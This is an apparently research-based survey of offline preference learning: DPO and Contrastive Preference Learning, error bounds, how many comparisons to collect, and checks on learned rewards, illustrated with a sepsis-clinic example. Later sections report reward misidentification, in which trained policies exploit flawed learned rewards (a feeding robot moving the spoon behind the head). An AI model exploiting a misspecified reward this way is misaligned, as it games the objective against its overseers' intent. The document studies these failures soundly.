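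*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) goes further and removes the value function as well. It assumes that people judge segments by regret, as in the earlier example of the patient in severe shock. Under a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy, the advantage of an action over the policy's average is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. The predicted preference then becomes

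P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α [ Σ γᵗ log π(a | s) over A − Σ γᵗ log π(a | s) over B ]))

where t counts the steps within a segment and α sets the scale. If a policy gives the actions in a two-step segment A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and those in B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the products are 0.3 and 0.1. With α = γ = 1, the predicted chance of preferring A is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the answers, which is ordinary supervised learning.

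*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring this method: people's choices may not follow summed rewards, and reinforcement learning on a learned reward is computationally difficult. The first reason favours the method only if the labellers judge by regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found that assuming regret led to better policies when people supplied the answers.

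The method also learns only from segments that people compared. Ten comparisons, each between two 50-step segments, contain only 1,000 steps. Unlike ordinary offline training, the method cannot join parts of other recorded trajectories.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) uses a score that is high for policies that agree with the answers. With human labels, its method, DPPO, matched or outperformed earlier preference-based methods, and on high-dimensional control tasks it outperformed offline methods that used the true reward. The answers can hardly contain more information about the true reward than the reward itself, so DPPO probably outperformed those offline methods partly because of how it trains its policy.

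Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper compares some of these methods on ten robot-arm tasks. IPL averaged 55.9, Contrastive Preference Learning 56.6, LiRE's ranked lists 60.5 and OPRIDE 67.3. A method with a separate transformer reward model averaged only 31.5, so using a separate reward model can work better or worse than direct training.

OPRIDE also chose its own questions, and the paper doesn't explain how the direct methods got theirs. Three of these tasks also appear in the experiment with random questions, where training with OPRIDE's discount scored 13.8 on peg-insert-side, 83.3 on reach and 28.7 on sweep, while Contrastive Preference Learning scored 54.7, 84.7 and 68.2. If Contrastive Preference Learning's questions were random too, direct training made much better use of ten answers than OPRIDE's training did, and OPRIDE's overall lead comes from better questions. A fair comparison of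 the training methods would give each one the same questions and answers.

### Language models as the short case

Responding to a prompt with a language model can be treated as a single-step problem in which the prompt x is the state and the whole response y is the action. No transition needs to be modeled after the response, so the transition penalty is unnecessary. Only the coverage of the comparisons and errors in the answers to them matter.

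The usual training starts from a reference model π_ref and looks for a policy with a high reward that stays close to it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the policy stays near the reference. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of 0.1%, and the reward model wrongly rates it 1 point above all the others. The response's probability rises to only 0.27% with β = 1, but to about 96% with β = 0.1. A β that is too small lets a single reward error distort the policy, and one that is too large leaves the policy almost unchanged from the reference.

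Zhu and colleagues regard staying close to the reference as a practical form of pessimism. It is crude because it discourages every departure to the same degree, no matter how often people have judged the new responses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the solution around to express the reward through the policy. As *PILAF* (2025) explains, any policy is the best one for the reward

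r(x, y) = β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The missing term containing Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. For a chosen response c and a rejected response r, DPO minimises

−log σ( β log (π(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)) − β log (π(r | x) / π_ref(r | x)) )

averaged over a fixed set of pairs, where σ is the logistic curve. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes the same objective without the minus sign and maximises it. Hejna and Sadigh show that IPL reduces to this method when there is only one step.

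DPO is simple and takes little compute because the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. This also means that the loss doesn't directly constrain the probabilities of responses outside the compared pairs. For example, if a prompt has three possible responses, and people compared only the first two and preferred the first, the loss favors raising the probability of the first relative to the second but doesn't directly constrain the probability of the third.

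| Response | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Never compared | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

With β = 1, policy 1 predicts the answer with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and policy 2 with probability 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. DPO's loss is therefore lower for policy 2, even though that policy usually gives a response that nobody has judged and has halved the probability of the response people chose.

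The objective from which DPO is derived would discourage this, because it penalises the policy's divergence from the reference, averaged over the policy's own responses. That divergence is 0.03 for policy 1 and 0.91 for policy 2. Training on fixed pairs enforces the penalty only through the responses in those pairs. If the comparisons linked every response that the reference might give, and each comparison had enough answers, training on the pairs would have the same solution as the original objective.

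The number of answers per pair also matters. If people prefer one response to another 60% of the time, collecting many answers keeps the fitted gap between them finite, although with β = 0.1 the best fit still multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 58. If people judge the pair only once, the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, just as the likelihood kept rising with C's reward. In practice, training stops before then, and what the network learns from other prompts also limits the change, but neither limit depends on how well the answers support it.

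A developer can check for this by generating responses from the trained model and asking people to compare them. This requires new answers from people, so the training data is no longer fixed, but generating another response to a prompt harms nobody, unlike trying a new treatment on a patient.

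## Deciding how many comparisons to collect

The methods described so far take the query budget as given, but someone has to set it. A clinic that has 100 answers and a poor policy could ask its doctors 100 more questions or look for more treatment records. Theory gives a rough estimate of how many answers are worth as much as a given number of records, but not of how many answers a particular clinic needs.

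### Two error bounds

Pace and colleagues prove one bound on suboptimality for questions about recorded pairs and another for questions about simulated pairs. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For recorded pairs, suboptimality is at most

H × R_max × C_T × √(c₁ L_T / N_T) + 2 × α × κ × C_R × √(c₂ L_R / N_R)

The first term is the transition error. N_T is the number of recorded transitions, H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and R_max is the highest possible return. C_T is the concentrability coefficient for transitions, which is large when the records cover the best policy poorly. L_T is a logarithm that grows slowly with the variety of transition models considered and with the confidence required, and c₁ is an unspecified constant.

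Quadrupling the number of transitions halves this term, ignoring the logarithm. The clinic has 25,370 stays, so it would need about 101,000 to halve its transition error with more stays alone. Halving C_T has the same effect. Records from a hospital that treats patients differently could therefore help more than a larger number of records from the same doctors. This term doesn't depend on the number of answers.

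The second term is the reward error, which falls as the number of answers, N_R, grows. L_R and c₂ play the same roles as before, and C_R measures how well the compared pairs cover the best policy. The factor α is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for the pairs on which the reward models disagree most. Since α may equal 1 for those pairs too, the theorem doesn't guarantee that selecting them helps.

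The remaining factor, κ, reflects how hard it is to infer the size of a return gap from answers. For the Bradley-Terry model it is

κ = exp(R_max) + 2 + exp(−R_max)

which is about 5 when R_max is 1 and about 150 when R_max is 5. A labeller prefers the better trajectory 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so it takes many answers to tell these gaps apart. For a target set at the same percentage of R_max, the bound requires about 35 times as many answers when R_max is 5 as when it is 1. This is a worst case, because it treats every pair as if its gap were as wide as possible.

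### Why simulated pairs remove the reward coverage factor

For simulated pairs, the first term is the same and the second is

2 × κ × √(c₂ L_R / N_R)

C_R no longer appears because the proof measures the reward error inside the learned transition model, and for the best offline policy instead of the best policy in the real environment. The best offline policy is the one that a cautious learner with these records would choose if it knew the true reward.

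If the true reward is among those that fit the answers, the best offline policy is one of Sim-OPRL's candidates. Sim-OPRL collects preferences on the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain, so no comparison involving the best offline policy can be more uncertain than that one. Suppose the plausible reward models differ by 0.05 in their predictions for the pairs people judged. Their predictions for the best offline policy could differ by 0.15 if the pairs were recorded and C_R is 3, but by at most 0.05 if the pairs were simulated.

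The argument assumes that the learner's function classes contain the true reward, the true transitions and the best policy. It also assumes that returns are bounded and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, even for simulated patients. Finally, it assumes that the program fits its models and finds its policies without optimisation error. In practice, Sim-OPRL's five candidates may not include the best offline policy.

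One step of the proof also seems to need more justification. It assumes that the pairs people have already judged are still the most uncertain. They were the most uncertain when the program chose them, but training on the answers reduces the uncertainty about those pairs, so others may be more uncertain by the end. The proof that α is at most 1 has the same problem.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound for the theoretical version of OPRIDE that accounts for this with an extra factor, the Eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest possible run of questions in which earlier answers never settle the next one. A reward with many independent features has a high Eluder dimension and takes more answers to learn.

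OPRIDE's bound is otherwise similar, with one term that shrinks with the square root of the number of records and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Both terms grow as the discount factor γ approaches 1, but the records term grows faster. If nothing else changes, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the records term by 10 and the answers term by about 3.2.

When the questions have to come from recorded trajectories, Yang and colleagues add a third term for coverage, and only more records can shrink it. In Pace and colleagues' bound, poor coverage instead multiplies the answers term, so more answers can compensate for it as long as C_R is finite. Yang and colleagues omit the proof of their third term. The term relies on how often the records visit each state, which is hard to reconcile with Zhan and colleagues' earlier result that step-by-step coverage can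 be too weak for learning from comparisons.

### Exchanging answers for records

Write ε for the largest suboptimality the clinic would accept and ε_T for its transition error. The answers have to bring the reward error below the difference between the two. Because that error falls with the square root of the number of answers, the number needed is of the order of

log(1/δ) / (ε − ε_T)²

If the target is a total error of 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, transition errors of 5, 10 and 15 leave 15, 10 and 5 points for the reward error. The numbers of answers required are then in the ratio 1 : 2.25 : 9. The last column below assumes that the transition error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records.

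| Transition error | Points left for reward error | Relative number of answers | Answers saved by doubling the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 40% |
| 15 | 5 | 9 | 72% |
| 19 | 1 | 225 | 98% |

The formula comes from an upper bound whose constants nobody knows, so it gives only the ratios between numbers of answers, not the numbers themselves. The first row could stand for 10 answers or 10,000. The ratios also describe how many answers are sufficient under the bound, and the number a method needs may grow more slowly. Yang and colleagues write that their theory aligns with their finding that about ten answers are usually enough, but nobody could have predicted ten from a bound with unknown constants.

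For small changes, the same assumption gives a simple rule. Increasing the records by 1% reduces the answers needed by about

ε_T / (ε − ε_T) per cent

At a transition error of 10 and a target of 20, the saving is 1%. If the clinic expected to need 300 answers, another 254 stays would save about three of them. That is not worth waiting for 254 new patients, but it is worthwhile if another hospital already has the records and can share them. At a transition error of 15, the same percentage increase in stays would save 3% of a much larger number of answers. Once the transition error reaches the target, the formula no longer gives a number of answers that would be sufficient.

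The transition error isn't a strict lower bound on a policy's loss, as a small example from Pace and colleagues shows. In a clinical version of it, one treatment succeeds with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4. The transition model estimates 0.5 for both but is much less certain about the first, so their lowest plausible probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. A cautious learner given the true reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, picks the second treatment and gets an expected reward 0.4 below that of the first. A learner with no information about the reward gives both treatments a worst-case value of 0 and may pick the better one by luck.

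### Experiments with larger and better datasets

Pace and colleagues varied the number of recorded runs in the Star MDP, their toy environment with five states. Sim-OPRL needed few answers to get within 20 points of the best return when there were many runs, but many more when there were few runs and the transition model was poor. The trend was similar when the questions were about uncertain recorded pairs.

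They tested the effect of data quality on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using datasets from a random policy, a moderately good policy, and a mixture of moderate and expert behaviour. The table gives the number of answers needed to come within 20 points of the best return, averaged over six runs.

| Records | Random recorded pairs | Uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
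| Random | 108 ± 9 | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 |
| Medium | 63 ± 8 | 49 ± 6 | 36 ± 8 |
| Medium-expert | 47 ± 8 | 45 ± 6 | 30 ± 8 |

Moving from random to medium-expert records reduced the number of answers needed by 20 with Sim-OPRL and by 61 with random pairs. Better records also removed most of the benefit of choosing uncertain recorded pairs, which saved about a third of the answers on the random data but only two of 47 on the medium-expert data, well within the margin of error. Some of the saving from better records may have little to do with the answers, because imitation also improves when the recorded behaviour is good.

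With 30 answers, Sim-OPRL scored 49 on the random data, 69 on the medium data and 80 on the medium-expert data. Pairs chosen at random scored 17, 43 and 57 on the same datasets. Sim-OPRL therefore did better on medium data than random pairs did on medium-expert data, so choosing comparisons well made up for somewhat worse data.

Better records did not always reduce the number of answers needed. When the optimal policy produced every run in the Star MDP, all the runs followed the same sequence of states and actions. Comparing two identical runs gives no information about the reward, and a single sequence gives little information about what other actions would do. After ten answers, both the transition model and the reward model were inaccurate. Both were also inaccurate when the records rarely included the best states. They were most accurate between these two extremes, where the records were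 most varied.

The inaccurate models mattered less in the toy example than they might seem to, since copying those optimal runs would already have been the best policy. A clinic whose doctors all follow one protocol can also copy it without collecting comparisons, but if the protocol isn't optimal, neither the clinic's records nor comparisons of them will show what to do instead. More varied records would then help more than any number of comparisons of the existing ones.

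Collecting more answers from doctors is more useful than collecting more records when the existing records already cover the candidate treatments well and doctors still disagree with the reward model about outcomes. The transition error is then small, so doubling the records would only slightly reduce the number of answers needed.

### Diminishing returns

Yang and colleagues trained OPRIDE with different numbers of answers on four simulated robot-arm tasks. They label the first column as imitation.

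| Task | 1 (imitation) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer | 13.2 | 50.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| coffee-push | 2.5 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
| disassemble | 9.3 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| push | 1.2 | 50.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 84.0 |

Each answer between the tenth and the twentieth added 1.4 points on average. Between the twentieth and the thirtieth, each added 0.4, and after the fiftieth, about 0.01. If a clinic had collected 100 answers here, the last 70 would have added little more than one point in total.

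This is much faster than the square-root rate in the bounds. The average score with ten answers was 19.3 points below the score with 100, and the gap fell to 5.8 with 20 answers and 1.3 with 30. At the square-root rate, it would have fallen only to 13.6 and 11.1. The bounds cover the hardest problems in a wide class, so they can be very loose for an ordinary one.

However, a plateau doesn't mean that the policy is good, as "Disassemble" levelled off below 40. The table doesn't show whether a policy trained on the true reward would have done better on the same records, so the cause of the low plateau could be the records, the training or the task.

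### What the answers cost

The table gives the time needed at ten seconds per answer and at two minutes, which is more realistic for a doctor comparing two hospital stays.

| Answers | Source of the number | At 10 seconds | At 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | OPRIDE, robot-arm tasks | under 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 225 | Sim-OPRL, sepsis simulation | 37.5 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| 90,000 | CQ2L, locomotion and mazes | 250 hours | 3,000 hours |

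These numbers come from different tasks and kinds of question, so they indicate only the scale of the work and can't be used to rank the methods. One person would need more than six full working weeks to supply the 90,000 answers that Zhou and colleagues got from a program.

The number of comparisons doesn't reflect how long labellers wait between them. OPRIDE retrains its reward and value models after every answer. Yang and colleagues report about an hour of training on one graphics card, but don't say whether that covers the whole run or a single round. If it covers a run of ten questions, a labeller would spend ten seconds on each answer and then wait about six minutes. If it covers one round, the ten questions would take about ten hours. Either way, the clinic would mostly be paying doctors to wait, unless it sent them one question at a time between other duties.

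Adding reward models to OPRIDE increases training time only a little because the models share all but their last layer. Going from two models to ten lengthened training on the "bin-picking" task from 1.1 to 1.3 hours. OPRL's seven separate networks would take longer to retrain.

Tuning also takes resources. OPRIDE lowers its discount only after collecting the answers, so a clinic could try ten discount settings on the same answers in perhaps ten hours of computing. Sim-OPRL's penalty for uncertain transitions also affects the candidates, and therefore the questions. If the clinic changed that penalty halfway through, some of its answers would concern behaviour that the new candidates avoid. Those answers would still be valid evidence about the reward, but less useful.

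### Asking in batches

Doctors wait less if the program asks many questions before retraining. With batches of 100, as in the sepsis simulation, 225 answers would take three batches, so the doctors would wait only twice. But the program can't use the answers to early questions in a batch to choose later ones. If it simply takes the 100 most uncertain pairs, many of the questions may be nearly the same.

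Optimal experimental design offers a way to avoid such repetition. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it in an online method that runs new policies in the environment. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as days on a ventilator. Each pair of trajectories then has a list of differences x, one for each feature, and a matrix V collects the information from all the questions so far:

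V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small starting amount, and the sum runs over the questions. The determinant of V is large when the questions test every combination of features well. A D-optimal design is the set of questions that maximizes this determinant.

For example, with two features and λ = 1, the determinant starts at 1. A batch contains ten candidate pairs. For each feature, one pair differs by 2 in that feature only, and four pairs differ by 0.5 in that feature only. Asking about all ten would raise the determinant to 6 × 6 = 36.

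The program chooses greedily, always adding the question that raises the determinant most. The pair with the large difference in the first feature raises it to 5. Repeating that question would raise it only to 9, while the pair with the large difference in the second feature would raise it to 25, so the program asks about that pair next. Asking the first question again raises the determinant to 45, which is more than 36, so the program stops after three questions instead of ten.

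Repeating a question makes sense in the model because each answer is partly random. But a doctor may remember their previous answer, so it would be better to ask another doctor the repeated question. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible information gain.

Their method also asks for comparisons in batches. It collects pairs of trajectories until the determinant, calculated as if people had already judged them all, has grown by a set factor since the last batch, and then asks people to judge the new pairs. Early batches are small, because a few new pairs add a lot of information, and later ones are larger. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time. Batching worsens the bound on the total loss during learning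 by a constant factor.

In the one experiment in their main text, a program balanced a simulated pole on a cart and answered its own questions using the true reward. Over ten runs, the versions with and without experimental design both performed about as well as training on the true reward, but the one with experimental design needed far fewer answers. The researchers acknowledge that in the worst case, any method must ask a number of questions proportional to the number of rounds.

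An offline method can use the same selection step, because the determinant depends on the features, not the answers. The clinic could assemble a pool of recorded or simulated pairs and choose a whole batch overnight. The guarantees don't apply offline, because they depend on running each new policy to generate the next pairs. The determinant also gives equal weight to information about every feature, so a pool full of irrelevant behaviour would produce varied but useless questions. Drawing the pool from Sim-OPRL's candidates would reduce that problem. A neural network has no fixed list of features, and using the outputs of its last hidden layer instead would only be an approximation.

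### Comparisons for language models

When a language model answers a single prompt, there are no transitions to learn, so the reward error can take up the whole tolerance. By the scaling given above, halving the target error requires four times as many comparisons.

Pace and colleagues cite two groups that, in 2024, chose language-model comparisons by uncertainty, much as OPRL chooses recorded pairs. Pace and colleagues suggest that comparing responses from several nearly optimal policies might work better, but they did not test this. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2024 guarantee by Das and colleagues for the one-step setting, where the error again shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Such a guarantee limits an active method's error, but it doesn't show that the method beats random choice on real prompts.

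The advantage may be smaller than in the Star MDP, for two reasons. A random pair of responses from the current model shows behaviour that the model is likely to produce, whereas a random pair of recorded segments may have nothing to do with the policy. Choosing pairs by disagreement also did no better than choosing them at random in Yang and colleagues' robot-arm experiment. A developer could test whether selection helps a particular model by giving half the budget to each method, drawing both sets of pairs from the same pool and counting the computing time spent on selection. If random choice did as well, the developer could collect all the answers at once and skip the retraining.

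### When to stop

The clinic can't plot its policy's true score against the number of answers, so it needs a stopping rule that uses only its own models. Sim-OPRL already trains one candidate policy for each reward model. After each batch, the clinic could calculate how much its current policy would lose if one of those reward models were right:

possible loss = the largest value, over all reward models i, of Vᵢ(candidate i) − Vᵢ(current policy)

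Vᵢ is the average return under reward model i in the learned transition model, and both values include the same penalty for uncertain transitions. The clinic would stop collecting comparisons when the possible loss stayed below a tolerance for two batches in a row, or when the budget ran out.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a tolerance of 0.4 in return corresponds to a doctor preferring the better course of treatment about 60% of the time. Suppose that after 40 answers the losses under five reward models are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. If the fifth model is right, a doctor would prefer its candidate's treatment about 82% of the time, so more questions are worthwhile. If the largest loss is 0.3 after 60 answers and 0.35 after 80, the clinic stops. Waiting for a second batch helps avoid stopping too early in a case like "coffee-push", where the score dipped between 10 and 20 answers and then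 rose again.

The rule's weakness is that it measures only agreement between reward models. If they all ranked treatment C first because of its lucky win in the earlier example, the possible loss would be zero and the clinic would stop collecting comparisons. The clinic could guard against this by requiring several comparisons of any treatment that the policy would use more often than the doctors did. This requirement still wouldn't catch an error in the transition model, which affects all the values alike, or the reward models' shared mistake about giving extra fluids to patients with heart failure.

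## Checking the learned reward and policy before use

After fitting a reward model and training a policy, the clinic has to decide whether the policy is safe to use. It has no simulator or true reward to score the policy with, so it needs indirect checks, and a bad policy can pass several of the obvious ones.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The usual test of a reward model is to keep some answered comparisons out of training and count how many the model predicts correctly. These comparisons come from the same records as the rest, so they test the model on the doctors' behaviour, which may differ from the new policy's.

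Suppose the doctors gave drug combination X in 1% of stays, X is the worst treatment, and a reward model ranks all the other treatments correctly but puts X first. If we draw held-out pairs at random, only about 2% include X, so the model's accuracy is 98%. A policy that maximises this reward gives X to everyone. If the doctors had used X in only 0.1% of stays, the accuracy would rise to 99.8% and the policy would be just as bad.

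The test is more informative when the records cover the policy's actions well. If a policy takes each action in each state at most C times as often as the records show, its average reward error is at most C times the average error on the records. An average error of 0.01 on the records therefore means an error of at most 0.05 for a policy with C = 5. For the policy that always gives X, C is 100 and the error can reach 1.

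Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the gap on three simulated robot tasks. They fitted each reward model to 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 comparisons from separate trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
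|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain the failures, because training did find the behavior that the reward model rated highest. On the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, while the far better policy trained on the true reward scored only 124.

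These policies trained online, where nothing kept them near the original data, so a pessimistic offline algorithm would probably have failed less badly. The 52,326 answers probably covered only a few hundred runs, because 324 trajectories can form exactly that many pairs.

Validation accuracy was a poor guide even for choosing between reward models. When Tien and colleagues simulated imperfect labellers, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. One labeller skipped any pair in which both trajectories were bad. The resulting model was at least as accurate as one trained on perfect answers but led to a much worse policy, perhaps because it never learned to tell bad trajectories from very bad ones. A clinic that lets its doctors skip questions should check whether they mostly skip the worst outcomes.

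Low accuracy is still a useful warning, although even a perfect model can score only 90% if the doctor gets 10% of the answers wrong. The clinic should hold out whole stays instead of single comparisons. Otherwise the same stay can appear in both training and testing, which makes the test too easy.

### When the reward model learns an incidental feature

In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, so the reward model could do well by using the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Count positions in front of the mouth as positive and positions behind it as negative:

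| Spoon position | Distance | Reward for a small absolute distance | Reward for a small signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | +30 | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards agree on every run that stays in front of the face. The second reward is highest when the spoon is behind the person's head, and the robot that Tien and colleagues trained did move it there. Researchers call this causal confusion, which means that the model relies on something that accompanied good outcomes in the data but did not cause them.

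The clinic could easily make the same mistake with blood pressure. Most patients with sepsis have blood pressure that is too low, so in nearly every comparison the stay with the higher pressure is the better one. A reward model might learn that higher is always better, and the policy would then keep giving vasopressors after the pressure had returned to normal.

Removing irrelevant inputs is one remedy. The reaching robot learned to spin because speed was slightly associated with reward in the training data, and it performed much better without the irrelevant inputs. Removing inputs did not help with feeding, where the misused input was the distance itself. The model also needs blood pressure, so the clinic would instead need comparisons that include patients whose pressure is too high.

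A missing input can cause the opposite problem. When the feeding robot's reward model had no information about the food, the policy trained on it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy with the same limited inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. So the reward model may need an input that the policy can do without.

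### What unlimited answers leave open

More answers of the right kind would correct the blood-pressure mistake, but other gaps would remain however many answers the doctors gave. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards would produce exactly the same answers, and whether the differences between them matter.

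Some differences are harmless. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with the same value for every starting state and 0 for states where a run ends. Then change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is 5 for a stable patient and 0 at admission and discharge. A patient who goes from admission to stable to discharge earns 5 extra points on becoming stable and loses 5 on leaving. The return is unchanged, so comparisons of complete stays can't detect the shaping, and the best policy stays the same. Two reward models can therefore differ widely step by step and be equally good, so it makes more sense to compare their returns or their policies.

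Shaping is harmless only if the discount stays the same. With γ = 0.99, becoming stable adds 4.95 points and leaving the stable state subtracts 5, which discounts to 4.95 one step earlier, so the two cancel. If OPRIDE applied its smaller discount of 0.7 to the first of these steps, the later loss would count as only 3.5, and the route through the stable state would look 1.45 points better than it is.

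A second gap is that the answers don't constrain the reward for transitions that never occur. Suppose the clinic's pharmacy blocks any order that combines two particular drugs. No stay contains the combination, so a reward of +10 for it fits the answers as well as −10. This makes no difference inside the clinic, but in a hospital without the pharmacy check, the policy might order both drugs because of that arbitrary reward. A learned simulator can cause the same problem if it rules out a complication that really happens.

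Rewards inferred from doctors' actions are even less reliable when the environment changes. Suppose a drug leads equally often to recovery and to a complication. A reward of +1 for recovery and −1 for the complication averages 0, and so does the reverse, so both explain a doctor's use of the drug equally well. In a hospital where only 10% of patients get the complication, the first averages 0.8 and the second −0.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward with this kind of ambiguity can imply almost anything wherever the transition probabilities change. Comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem because people see which outcome occurred.

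The third gap can matter even if the environment stays the same. A doctor who never makes mistakes reveals the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Suppose full recovery is worth 1, death 0, and survival with lasting damage either 0.5 or 0.9. One treatment always leaves lasting damage, and another gives a 70% chance of recovery and a 30% chance of death, for an average of 0.7. The doctor ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, but the second treatment is better if damage is worth 0.5, and the first is better if it is worth 0.9.

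The Bradley-Terry model estimates the distances between rewards from how often people choose the worse option, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model describes their mistakes. But nearly every doctor would choose full recovery over lasting damage every time, which leaves few mistakes to estimate from. The clinic could instead ask whether certain survival with lasting damage is better or worse than a 70% chance of recovery with a 30% chance of death. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited answers to questions like this determine the reward well enough to find the best policy in a fixed environment.

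### Estimating a policy's return from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return a new policy would earn from records that a different policy produced. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to stays in which the doctors did what the new policy would do. The weight of a stay is the product, over its steps, of

(new policy's probability of the recorded action) / (doctors' probability of that action)

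and the estimate is the average of weight × return over all the stays.

Suppose 100 patients each received one dose. Of the 20 who got a high dose, 15 recovered, and of the 80 who got a low dose, 48 recovered. The new policy gives the high dose 80% of the time. High-dose patients have a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and low-dose patients a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The estimated recovery rate is (15 × 4 + 48 × 0.25) / 100, or 72%, compared with 63% in the records.

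Over many steps, the ratios multiply and a few stays can dominate the result. A common measure of how many stays the estimate really rests on is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If five stays have weights of 8, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effective sample size is about 1.5, so the five provide little more information than a single stay. Two other methods avoid multiplying probability ratios across time steps. One fits a value function for the new policy, and the other runs the policy in a transition model. Both have to extrapolate where there are few records.

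None of these methods corrects for information that the doctors used but that is missing from the records, as in the earlier example, where doctors gave high doses mainly to patients who looked close to death.

The clinic also needs a return to put into the formula. If it used the learned reward, the result would estimate the learned return, with all of that reward's errors. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, even a perfect estimate of the learned return would be 277 for the policy trained on the learned reward and 124 for the one trained on the true reward. Their true returns were −27 and 129, so anyone relying on that estimate would select the wrong policy.

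It is better to judge the policy by an outcome that was not used to fit the reward, such as survival or days free of organ support. No such outcome captures everything the doctors care about, which is why the clinic asked for comparisons. But if the learned return rises while estimated survival falls, the clinic has good reason to suspect the reward model.

### Choosing settings without a simulator

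Published experiments usually score the finished policy in the real simulator, and some also compare settings there. Pace and colleagues chose their penalty weights by hand and acknowledge that tuning is difficult in offline reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues' earlier test of six values for OPRIDE's lower discount shows how much tuning can matter. The value they use in their main results, 0.7, had the highest simulator score, 84.7. The average over all six was 76.2, which is what a clinic could expect if it picked one at random. Published scores may therefore come from settings that suit the task unusually well.

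The clinic could first tune its settings on a public sepsis simulator, though the best settings there may not be the best for its own records. It could also ask its doctors to compare the predicted behaviour of a few candidate policies with usual care. If six policies were all as good as usual care and each had 20 comparisons, the luckiest would win about 64% of them, so the clinic should test the winning policy again with new comparisons.

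### A checking procedure

The clinic can combine these checks in the following order:

1. Test the reward model on held-out stays, separately for each treatment decision that the policy might change.
2. With the same algorithm, train one policy on a zero reward and another by imitation, and find the patients for whom the learned policy acts differently from both.
3. Repeat the reward and policy training with different random seeds, and train a policy on each member of the reward ensemble. Compare the treatments they choose.
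4. Ask doctors fresh questions about the learned policy's predicted behaviour.
5. List the decisions for which the records contain few similar patients given the same treatment, and have a doctor review them.

In some of the experiments described earlier, the trivial rewards at step 2 did nearly as well as a learned reward. The clinic can't score its policies the way those experiments did, but it can see where they differ. If all three policies choose the same treatment at 97% of recorded steps, the doctors' answers can only have improved the choices at the remaining 3%, so the review can concentrate on those steps.

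Step 3 can expose causal confusion. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid tasks with a misleading clue. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If the runs in the data go straight to the goal and stop there, still water looks like the aim. They learned the reward offline and then trained policies online with five seeds. On a task with lava, standard preference learning averaged 8.7, with a spread of 12.8 because only some seeds led to the wrong aim.

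Their own method, which builds a ranked list of runs, averaged 17.7 with a spread of 2.0, but they describe the statistical evidence for its advantage as not particularly strong. Choosing separate pairs by information gain didn't reliably help. On the simplest task, it averaged 7.3, compared with 12.9 for the standard method.

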